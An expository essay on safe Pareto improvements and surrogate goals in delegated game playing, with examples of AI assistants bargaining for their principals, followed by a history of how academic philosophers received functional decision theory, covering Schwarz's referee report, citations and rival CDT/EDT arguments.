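Calculating the benefit of a surrogate goal requires an estimate of how often the delegate gives in, and the delegate's owner may not have one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) examines what people can achieve without such estimates. In the paper's model, several principals each have a delegate who plays a game on their behalf. The principals trust their delegates' judgement but cannot predict what the delegates will do.

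In their main example, the countries of Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An army is always worth having, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both countries are armed and both demand the desert, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

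The countries can do better by agreeing to instruct their commissions not to raise armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3, although without armies it is worth 1 to each country. Each commission follows these new instructions only if the other country has given its commission the same ones.

| What the commissions would have done with armies | Result for each country | Equivalent choice without armies | Result for each country |
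|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | Both demand | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | Neither demands | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same demands. The only difference is that a harmless dispute replaces war. This is a safe Pareto improvement because neither country can end up worse off, whatever the commissions would have done. If each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, independently of the other, each country's expected payoff would rise from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know these probabilities to see that the new instructions are better.

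The argument depends on two assumptions about delegates. First, they never choose a dominated act, and removing such an act doesn't change how they play. Second, once all dominated acts are removed, they play equivalent games in equivalent ways. Two games are equivalent, or "isomorphic", if renaming acts and changing the scale of each player's utility can turn one game into the other.

The second assumption can fail if names matter. For example, commissions might demand the desert more boldly when they know that a clash cannot lead to war, and a country that would have received 2 could then end up in a dispute worth 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that the description of the game should include anything relevant about the context, in which case the two games may not be equivalent. A surrogate goal can fail in the same way if the delegate takes surrogate threats less seriously.

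Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that principals can reach any safe Pareto improvement in a Nash equilibrium, provided that the original game gives each of them at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. The principals submit programs that can read each other, so if one country sends different instructions, the other's commission can respond by raising an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. The problem is much easier if delegates choose between meaningless tokens, which the principals then translate into real outcomes or lotteries over those outcomes.

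Sometimes only one principal has to change anything, as with Baumann's surrogate goal. In one example, two robots work on projects and share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot always does better by trying to steal the resource, so the second guards it closely, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid stealing and make the robot value each remaining option as much as it would have valued the corresponding theft. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource. Each owner's payoff rises by at least 1, whichever projects the robots choose.

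An agreement can raise every principal's expected payoff without being safe. Suppose the delegates are equally likely to produce payoffs of 4 and 0 or of 0 and 4. A guaranteed 3 for each principal is better than an average of 2, but the principal who would have received 4 is worse off. There may also be several safe improvements that favour different principals, who then have to bargain over which to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal can accept whichever one the others demand, since it will usually still be an improvement.

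### Whether anyone would agree to one

A safe Pareto improvement is better than the default but may not be the best choice. Aliceland might prefer to order its commission to demand the desert no matter what, hoping that Bobbesia will back down. Oesterheld later called this a gap in the justification for these schemes.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, try to close this gap for principals who have probabilities for what others will do. Each principal independently submits a program that can read the others' programs. In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals, A and B, and can choose from three slots. The first slot is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both principals get nothing.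 This could happen if each principal tells its assistant to insist on the slot that principal prefers, expecting the other to yield.

A "renegotiation" program first computes what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If they would fail to agree, it proposes a better outcome, such as the third slot, and accepts it if the other program proposes the same. Otherwise it follows the original plan. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that adding this step never lowers a principal's expected utility if the principal is certain that others won't treat a program worse for being willing to renegotiate.

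Principals might still disagree about which improvement to propose, so in a more elaborate version each program offers a set of acceptable outcomes. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Under similar assumptions, principals have no reason to reject programs that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff they could get from an efficient outcome. That payoff is 1 in the meeting example. An assistant that accepts the third slot gives the other principal only what they would have got by yielding, so it doesn't reward them for holding out.

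The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda lists several weaknesses in this result. The result assumes that principals commit at the same time and that their programs can verify exactly how other programs would have behaved in different circumstances. The more elaborate algorithm also needs revision, because it offers its fallback to opponents who have bargained more aggressively.

Safer conflict may also lead people to make higher demands. In the threat example, the owner loses 10 if the delegate refuses before the change and nothing if it refuses afterwards, so an owner who can still adjust the delegate has a reason to make it refuse more often. Threateners who foresee this will return to the original target. The Center therefore thinks that surrogate goals may work only if the delegate receives them before anyone decides anything else about how it should bargain.

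### Versions without delegates

It may be difficult to prove that a delegate cares about an artificial goal. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) instead uses promises that others can check afterwards and that courts or the players' reputations could enforce. The players can then take part themselves instead of delegating.

In their example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. If one sends its navy and the other relies on diplomacy, the first gets 5 and the second 0. If both use diplomacy, each gets 2, and if both send their navies, each gets −10. The countries write "navy" or "diplomacy" on pieces of paper and reveal them together. They have promised to turn each pair of answers into an agreed lottery over real actions, so that a payoff of v becomes 0.6v + 2. The country that would have got 5 still gets 5, its opponent gets 2 instead of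 0, and if both write "diplomacy", each gets 3.2. The paper gives −5.5 for two navies, but its formula yields −4, which the countries can reach with an even chance of war or joint control. The new game is equivalent to the original and at least as good for both countries in every case.

The lotteries work because they include an action neither country would take on its own, which is to claim the whole seaway, including the part inside the other's territory. If both do this and only one sends its navy, they get 8 and −1, which add up to more than 5 and 0. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) also allow players to pay each other, destroy some of their own winnings, or sell outsiders a contract that depends on the result. With such contracts, safe improvements exist for almost any game in which the players' total payoff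 can vary. In randomly generated games, the new methods found improvements much more often than earlier ones, and payments between players helped most. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to an outsider who decides which game two other people will play.

### What the scheme owes to MIRI's theories

Discussions of UDT and FDT often discuss a policy of refusing to give in to threats, which leads to FDT's disputed advice in Schwarz's Blackmail case. This policy is supposed to make threats rarer, whereas a surrogate goal makes the threats that still occur less harmful. An owner could use both, since a threatener may carry out a threat even against a delegate that never gives in.

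The Center's history credits Oesterheld with the idea and says that Yudkowsky independently considered a similar one in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. Baumann discusses that article in his post and thanks Demski and Stuart Armstrong, among others, for comments. Near the end, he briefly suggests that UDT may be a "cleaner" way to reach the same conclusions.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's reference list contains no paper on TDT, UDT or FDT. They build mainly on work by economists and computer scientists about programs that read each other's code, going back to Preston McAfee in 1984, and they compare their approach with earlier work by Amartya Sen and Werner Raub. The closest link to MIRI is a 2014 paper that Yudkowsky co-wrote on cooperation between programs through Löb's theorem. It is part of the research on FairBot and doesn't require the principals to follow FDT.

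Their assumption that delegates play equivalent games equivalently compares what the same delegates would do in two different games. Although it may sound like FDT's claim that processes computing the same function must give the same output, it doesn't require a principal to treat their own choice as determining anyone else's.

A principal who follows CDT can therefore adopt the scheme. If the threatener will inspect the delegate before choosing a target, installing a surrogate goal causes the threat to change, and the expected loss falls from 5.8 to 1.8. The countries' agreement over the desert also needs only binding instructions. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, a principal's beliefs about the other programs don't depend on which program the principal submits, so a follower of CDT can do the same calculation.

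Decision theory matters more if Alice has no delegate and can't change her own goals. Suppose Bob threatens to make the sphere. Under CDT, Alice refuses to pay, because paying costs her 3 and the sphere does her no harm. If Bob can predict this, he will threaten her life instead. The case resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, in which someone who will have no reason to pay later cannot get help now. Baumann points out that a follower of UDT would not have to change her goals. If the best policy is to treat the sphere as though she cared about it, she will follow that policy when Bob threatens to make it.

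The theories can also differ when Bob has already chosen his target by predicting whether Alice will adopt a surrogate goal. CDT then gives her no reason to adopt one in response to that threat, because her choice cannot change the prediction. UDT and FDT can still recommend adopting one, for the same reason that they recommend one-boxing.

Yudkowsky raised a different objection, that an agent with a surrogate goal may not want to keep it. Once Alice really cares about platinum spheres, she has a reason to adopt another surrogate goal to protect them from threats, or to remove the first one so that nobody can exploit it. Baumann replies that Alice could commit to making no further changes, and that the problem doesn't seem to arise under UDT. An owner who uses a delegate could prevent such changes by controlling how the delegate can be modified.

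In its agenda, the Center sets aside whether UDT makes commitments unnecessary and treats a decision to follow UDT as itself a commitment. It leaves open how an AI system's views on decision theory would affect the system's willingness to accept a safe Pareto improvement, and plans to delegate that question to future AI research assistants.

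## How far the ideas travelled, and why no further

Safe Pareto improvements can appeal to people whatever decision theory they hold. Supporters of FDT had a harder task, because they wanted philosophers to give up both leading theories. Since 2018, several philosophers have cited FDT and a few have used it in arguments about something else, but it is hard to find an academic decision theorist who accepts it as correct.

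### One rejected paper and one published paper

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the whole theory in *Functional Decision Theory*, while Levinstein and Soares argued for it from a handful of cases in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Both papers were circulating by the end of 2017, but only *Cheating Death in Damascus* appeared in a philosophy journal.

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory and published his main complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already gone through one round of revision and still had serious problems. Schwarz doesn't normally publish his reports, but he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares are well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory has had trouble getting attention from philosophers.

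He thought a publishable paper should make a significant point, express it clearly, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. In his view, this paper met only the first standard. His first complaint was that it was confused about what an FDT agent is supposed to imagine. He also complained that it neglected Fisher and Gauthier and left its impossible suppositions unexplained.

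For much of the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to disagree with CDT about what would happen if an agent took one box. Suppose the predictor has left the second box empty. In ordinary English, an agent who took only that box would get nothing, yet Yudkowsky and Soares seem to hold that the agent would get a million. Schwarz grants that their claim can be read as true if the predictor is reliable enough, since one can imagine the earlier prediction changing along with the choice. But FDT would then be a version of CDT, because in CDT an act's value depends on what would happen if the agent performed it.

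That can't be what they mean, because FDT sometimes judges an act by situations in which nobody performs it. In the blackmail case, refusing is supposed to be better because people who would refuse seldom receive a threat, and without a threat there is nothing to refuse. Schwarz suggested dropping every claim about what would happen if the agent performed the act, and having the agent suppose only that FDT recommends it. The blackmail case also casts doubt on the claim that Joyce's theorem covers FDT, because Joyce assumes that the act takes place in every situation the agent imagines when evaluating it.

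Schwarz considered the paper's criticisms of CDT and EDT "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". For example, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if followers of EDT are certain they will perform an act, EDT tells them to perform it. Schwarz could only guess at the reasoning, which might be that the alternative has probability zero, its expected utility is therefore undefined, and any number is greater than something undefined. Many philosophers reject the second step, and he saw no reason to believe the third. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that CDT makes an agent imagine a different act while its decision function stays the same. Schwarz replied that someone who imagines taking one box can also imagine that their decision function returned "one box". He added that the paper ignores nearly all detailed formulations of CDT.

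Schwarz attributes the paper's rejection mostly to its writing, and denies that it was rejected because its authors were outsiders. He calls many of Yudkowsky's forum posts "gems", and he thought a few more rounds of revision could have made the paper publishable. He also points out that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence about the theory.

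*Cheating Death in Damascus* took three years to reach print. Soares was already answering a reader's questions about it in April 2017 (MIRI, *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, 2017), and he and Levinstein presented it at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle that May. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced that it had been accepted by the *Journal of Philosophy*, which the newsletter said voters had once ranked second in the field for quality. The paper appeared in May 2020.

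Levinstein and Soares's abstract changed before publication. In the 2017 preprint and an anonymised manuscript prepared for the journal, CDT and EDT "both face fatal counterexamples". The published abstract drops the word "fatal". The referees may have prompted the change, or Levinstein and Soares may have made it on their own, but it addresses Schwarz's complaint about the other paper, that defenders of CDT and EDT don't agree that their theories are faulty. The published abstract also omits the preprint's last sentence, in which Levinstein and Soares acknowledged that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of impossible suppositions and of similarity between algorithms.

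The two papers defend essentially the same theory, so their different outcomes suggest that something other than the theory kept FDT out of the journals. Levinstein and Soares started from a puzzle that Gibbard and Harper had published, and responded in detail to Joyce's treatment of it. One of them was also an academic philosopher. The comparison does not establish which of these differences mattered, or whether their paper simply had more sympathetic referees.

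### Citation and use

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on CDT, which cites work as recent as September 2024, has one sentence on FDT. It credits the theory to Levinstein and "Suares" and presents it as a way to handle decision instability, "even though it permits one-boxing in Newcomb's Problem". "Permits" is too weak, since FDT requires one-boxing when the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure. "Even though" also implies that one-boxing is a drawback, while Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a main attraction of the theory.

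Gallow's proposal for unstable cases appeared in the same journal in the same year. The entry gives a formula for it and describes an objection to it, but gives no formula for FDT and lists no replies to it. Gallow's proposal changes how causal decision theorists compare options, so they could adopt or criticise it without first settling what it means for two processes to compute the same function.

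A short encyclopedia entry is still an uneven measure of influence. The bibliography omits the theories of Fisher, Gauthier and Meacham, although all three came from academic philosophers. It also omits Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and all of Dai's work, but includes Spohn's causal argument for one-boxing. Weirich, who wrote the entry, notes that the literature is vast and that he covers only part of it.

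*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) makes more use of FDT. It returns to Lewis's charge that EDT recommends managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis about EDT but think that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove the point. FDT also recommends one-boxing, but because of what depends on the agent's decision procedure, not because one-boxing is good news. Meacham's theory recommends it for yet another reason. So the fact that a theory recommends one-boxing doesn't by itself show that it favours ignorance over bad news.

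The difference between CDT, EDT and FDT can be explained with a formula of Skyrms's that divides the world into factors upstream and downstream of the act. A follower of CDT treats the probability of the upstream factors as fixed, while a follower of EDT lets it vary with the act. FDT has the same form as CDT but puts the dividing line at the decision procedure. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is upstream of the physical act of taking a box but downstream of the procedure.

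Isaacs and Levinstein argue against EDT with a case that involves no exotic predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin. They will release John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Meanwhile, he goes through two rounds in which a light flashes. After heads, each flash is green with probability 90% and red with probability 10%, and after tails the chances are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is red too. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John knows that he will make the same choice every time he sees red, and he now sees red.

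If John is someone who doesn't pay, red means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, he may be in the second round after a green flash in the first, in which case the two flashes would cancel out and leave the chance of torture at 50%. Since he doesn't know which round he is in, his credence in torture is between 50% and 90%. If he weights each possible history by the number of red flashes it contains, paying lowers his credence from 90% to about 87%. EDT then recommends paying, provided he minds torture enough. But paying only makes the signal less informative. CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the dollar, because neither John's act nor his decision procedure affects the coin.

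John's case is a purer example of managing the news than paying not to look inside Newcomb's opaque box, because no later choice depends on what John learns. In the Newcomb case, paying at least prevents a later choice that the agent already expects to regret. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a weak point in John's case. Some philosophers hold that John should learn from the flash only that he sees red at least once. On that view, his credence in torture is about 84% whether he pays or not, and EDT no longer recommends paying.

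Isaacs and Levinstein use FDT only for contrast. They set aside "the merits or demerits of fdt" and note that causal decision theorists will still object to its verdicts, its counterfactuals and perhaps its metaphysics. A reader could accept their whole argument and still reject FDT. Other philosophers and computer scientists have also used the theory without adopting it. One is Kocurek, whose paper on impossible suppositions examines it more closely than any other work by a philosopher who favours CDT.

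| Work | What it does with FDT | Judgement on FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Greene (2018) | Compares it with Meacham's theory | May solve a problem with Meacham's theory, but needs more testing |
| MacDermott and colleagues (2023) | Defines it with mechanised causal graphs | Updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute |
| Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) | Contrasts it with EDT | None |
| Kocurek (2024) | Removes the impossible suppositions for most agents | Prefers CDT |
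| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | Mentions it as a response to instability | None, apart from the remark about one-boxing |

### Whether any academic accepts it

Levinstein, who has developed and defended FDT in print, was the obvious candidate for an academic decision theorist who accepts it. An undated University of Illinois profile calls him a proponent of FDT "on some days". The profile also lists a grant from a fund that collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, so it probably dates from around then. In 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote that one academic decision theorist accepted FDT, meaning Levinstein, then corrected the number to "literally zero" on learning that he does not. The correction comes from the blogger, not Levinstein, but it is consistent with the profile and with the neutral tone of Levinstein's 2024 paper.

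The figure of zero is less certain. No survey has asked decision theorists about FDT. The PhilPapers survey asked only about Newcomb's problem, and one-boxers may follow EDT or some other theory. The blogger's claim is based on familiarity with the field. In an earlier forum debate, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* similarly claims that people who know about decision theory respond to FDT with "derision and laughter". Heighn, the opponent in that debate, answered that such people should write up a critique, but few have. When MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in 2019, he knew of one other public discussion by an academic decision theorist. He wrote his own only because Carl Shulman suggested a quick way to understand the disagreement.

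Some defenders of FDT reply that academics are not the only relevant experts. Accomplished philosophers now also work at AI companies and independent research organisations, and these defenders say that a significant share of them accept some form of FDT. This is a fair objection to counting only professors, especially for a theory that grew out of AI research. Demski, for example, is a researcher outside the universities and defends the updateless approach in detail. But the defenders who make this reply give no names or figures, so it doesn't show how common acceptance is among these philosophers. They also don't explain why colleagues with similar training who stayed in universities remain unconvinced.

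### Arguing within the existing debate

Researchers linked to the Center on Long-Term Risk instead addressed the old dispute between CDT and EDT, without asking readers to adopt a new theory. Two of the resulting papers appeared in leading philosophy journals in 2021.

MacAskill, Aron Vallinder, Oesterheld, Shulman and Treutlein published *The Evidentialist's Wager* in the *Journal of Philosophy*, a year after Levinstein and Soares's paper. They consider an altruist who is unsure whether CDT or EDT is correct. They argue that she should hedge, giving more weight to whichever theory implies higher stakes, and that this will often mean following EDT even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct.

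For example, suppose an altruist faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes contain doses of a life-saving medicine. The transparent box holds one dose, and the opaque box holds ten if a perfect predictor forecast one-boxing and none otherwise. Two-boxing saves one more life according to CDT, while one-boxing saves nine more according to EDT. Now suppose that she is one of N people who face the same problem and are certain to choose alike. She cares about all the patients, so for EDT the advantage of one-boxing grows to 9N lives. For CDT the advantage of two-boxing is still one life, because her choice does not affect the others.

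If her credence in CDT is 99%, she should take one box when:

0.01 × 9N > 0.99 × 1

That requires N to be greater than 11, so a dozen people who choose alike are enough. A very large universe could contain vastly more. ECL uses the same premise to argue for a bargain with distant civilisations, but here it supports a conclusion about which theory to act on.

The argument has no force for someone who is certain of CDT, or who cares only about their own money. It also requires a common scale for comparing the stakes under each theory, and a critic can reject hedging between theories of rationality altogether. N also has no obvious limit. With enough correlated agents, the inequality would require her to follow EDT even if she thought it had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being correct, and many people distrust reasoning in which such a tiny probability determines the choice.

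In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, published in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, Oesterheld and Conitzer attack CDT directly. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in every box she expected the buyer to leave. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer can't make a random choice that she can't foresee.

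The buyer can take at most one box, so the seller must have filled at least one. At least one box therefore has a 50% or greater chance of containing $3. CDT values that box at $1.50 or more and recommends buying. But the seller probably predicted whichever box the buyer takes, so that box contains $3 only a quarter of the time. It is worth $0.75 on average, and the buyer loses an average of 25 cents. EDT recommends keeping the dollar. Resolving not to buy doesn't help a follower of CDT, because a buyer who is confident of leaving both boxes should expect both to be full, which makes buying look even better.

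In a second version, the seller offers, on the day before the sale but after the prediction, to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A follower of CDT who foresees buying a box and losing 25 cents on average will pay, and is then certain to be 20 cents poorer than someone who ignored both offers. Philosophers call a series of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

Defenders of CDT have a standard reply to arguments of this second kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common view is that rationality applies to the choices an agent directly controls, and a sequence is rational if each choice in it is. The buyer on the first day can't control what they will do on the second, so paying 20 cents to avoid that second choice may be reasonable. This reply doesn't help with the first version, which has only one choice. In that version, a defender of CDT has to accept the expected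 loss, as two-boxers already do in Newcomb's problem, or dispute the description of the case.

Neither paper needs a theory of impossible suppositions. Both use ordinary probabilities, so a referee can check every step, and both give readers reasons to move towards a view that established philosophers such as Ahmed already defend. Both appeared in good journals, but by at least one measure they are less prominent than FDT, since the encyclopedia entry cites *Cheating Death in Damascus* and neither of them. Arguing within the existing debate avoided the objections that FDT met, but it didn't guarantee that anyone would accept the papers' conclusions.

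### Explanations for the limited uptake

Poor presentation explains the paper's rejection better than it explains FDT's reception since. Schwarz had found serious errors in the paper that had nothing to do with whether FDT was correct. He said that being unconvinced was no reason to reject a paper, since he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads in journals. Philosophers have had a properly refereed statement of the theory since 2020, but it still has not gained acceptance.

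The unfinished state of the theory has had a more lasting effect. MacAskill called FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note", because nobody can tell what follows from it without an account of its suppositions. Demski replied that the vagueness was partly deliberate, which explains why that account is missing but doesn't provide it. MacAskill also found it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper never mentions Demski's standard of judging policies by the prior. A philosopher who relied on the paper would have missed what a leading defender considers the main point. According to the preprint of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, much of the theory developed through largely unpublished dialogue, which put outsiders at a further disadvantage.

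Philosophers can work on a theory with gaps, as Kocurek and MacDermott's group have done. Accepting one is harder, because they must trust that someone will fill the gaps in a way that preserves the theory's attractive verdicts. EDT also has many critics, but its formula uses conditional probabilities, which are well understood, and it has kept a minority of committed defenders.

Many philosophers also find FDT's verdicts absurd. MacAskill thinks its advice in Bomb is much less plausible than the worst advice of either CDT or EDT. This probably explains much of the resistance, though philosophers do publish and even hold views with strange verdicts. Meacham published a theory that recommends leaving the $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and evidentialists accept paying the blackmailer in the termite case. FDT's difficulty is that its foundation is also unfinished. Philosophers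 might tolerate the verdicts if the foundation persuaded them, or wait for the foundation if they liked the verdicts. FDT also started with few likely supporters, since most decision theorists favour two-boxing.

Another explanation is that the two communities are answering different questions. Philosophers mostly ask what makes an act rational, while AI researchers ask what kind of agent to build. Someone who accepts CDT can agree that nobody should build an AI that always follows it, because an AI that others can predict will often do better by following another procedure. MacAskill's distinction between a standard for judging acts and a procedure for making decisions supports this explanation.

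This explains why supporters of FDT keep citing how well its followers do and why philosophers keep finding that irrelevant, but it doesn't explain the whole dispute. Levinstein and Soares presented FDT as a rival theory "of rational action", and Yudkowsky and Soares compared it directly with CDT and EDT, so philosophers were not misreading them. Some supporters also deny that there are two questions. They point out that the rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a calculator, and they expect the same of the rules for good decisions. The question about agents was also already familiar to philosophers. Gauthier and McClennen had asked which dispositions and plans serve people best, and their answers remained minority views too.

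In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai suggests that MIRI "perhaps mispositioned FDT" as a clear advance, and that philosophers might have been more interested to hear that this line of thought had turned one big open problem into many. One concerns the selfishness that UDT can't represent. A selfish person who is about to be copied would like each copy to make a small sacrifice to help the other, but once the copies exist, each would rather keep what it has. Another is how humans, who can't read their own source code, could work out which other agents' decisions are linked to theirs. Dai also lists the game in which a few followers of CDT do better than a population of timeless agents, and says that most of these problems are still wide open.

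The change from "fatal counterexamples" to "counterexamples" fits Dai's diagnosis, and so does Schwarz's irritation with repeated claims that FDT "outperforms" its rivals. But bold claims are common in this literature. Oesterheld and Conitzer put theirs in a title, and Isaacs and Levinstein open by stating that EDT is flawed. Those claims were narrower, and each came with a single case that readers could check. A more modest paper might have attracted more people to FDT's open problems, as Dai hoped, but it would not have given anyone a new reason to accept the theory.

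These explanations overlap, and we can't separate them by looking at one theory's history. If Yudkowsky and Soares had explained their suppositions fully, their paper would also have been clearer, its verdicts more definite and its claims easier to justify. No other theory from LessWrong went through the same journals with only one of these faults. The papers by the Center's researchers are an imperfect comparison because they differ from the FDT papers in authors, conclusions and favoured theory. We therefore can't tell from FDT's reception how philosophers treat ideas from internet forums in general.

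It may matter as much that the people best placed to finish the theory turned to other work. Levinstein and Soares planned a series of papers, but the University of Illinois profile describes Levinstein's interests as shifting towards AI alignment. MIRI gave up its old research programme. Dai mostly stopped working on decision theory and moved to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Academic theories usually spread through years of replies, revisions and new students, and FDT lost most of its early developers before this had properly begun.
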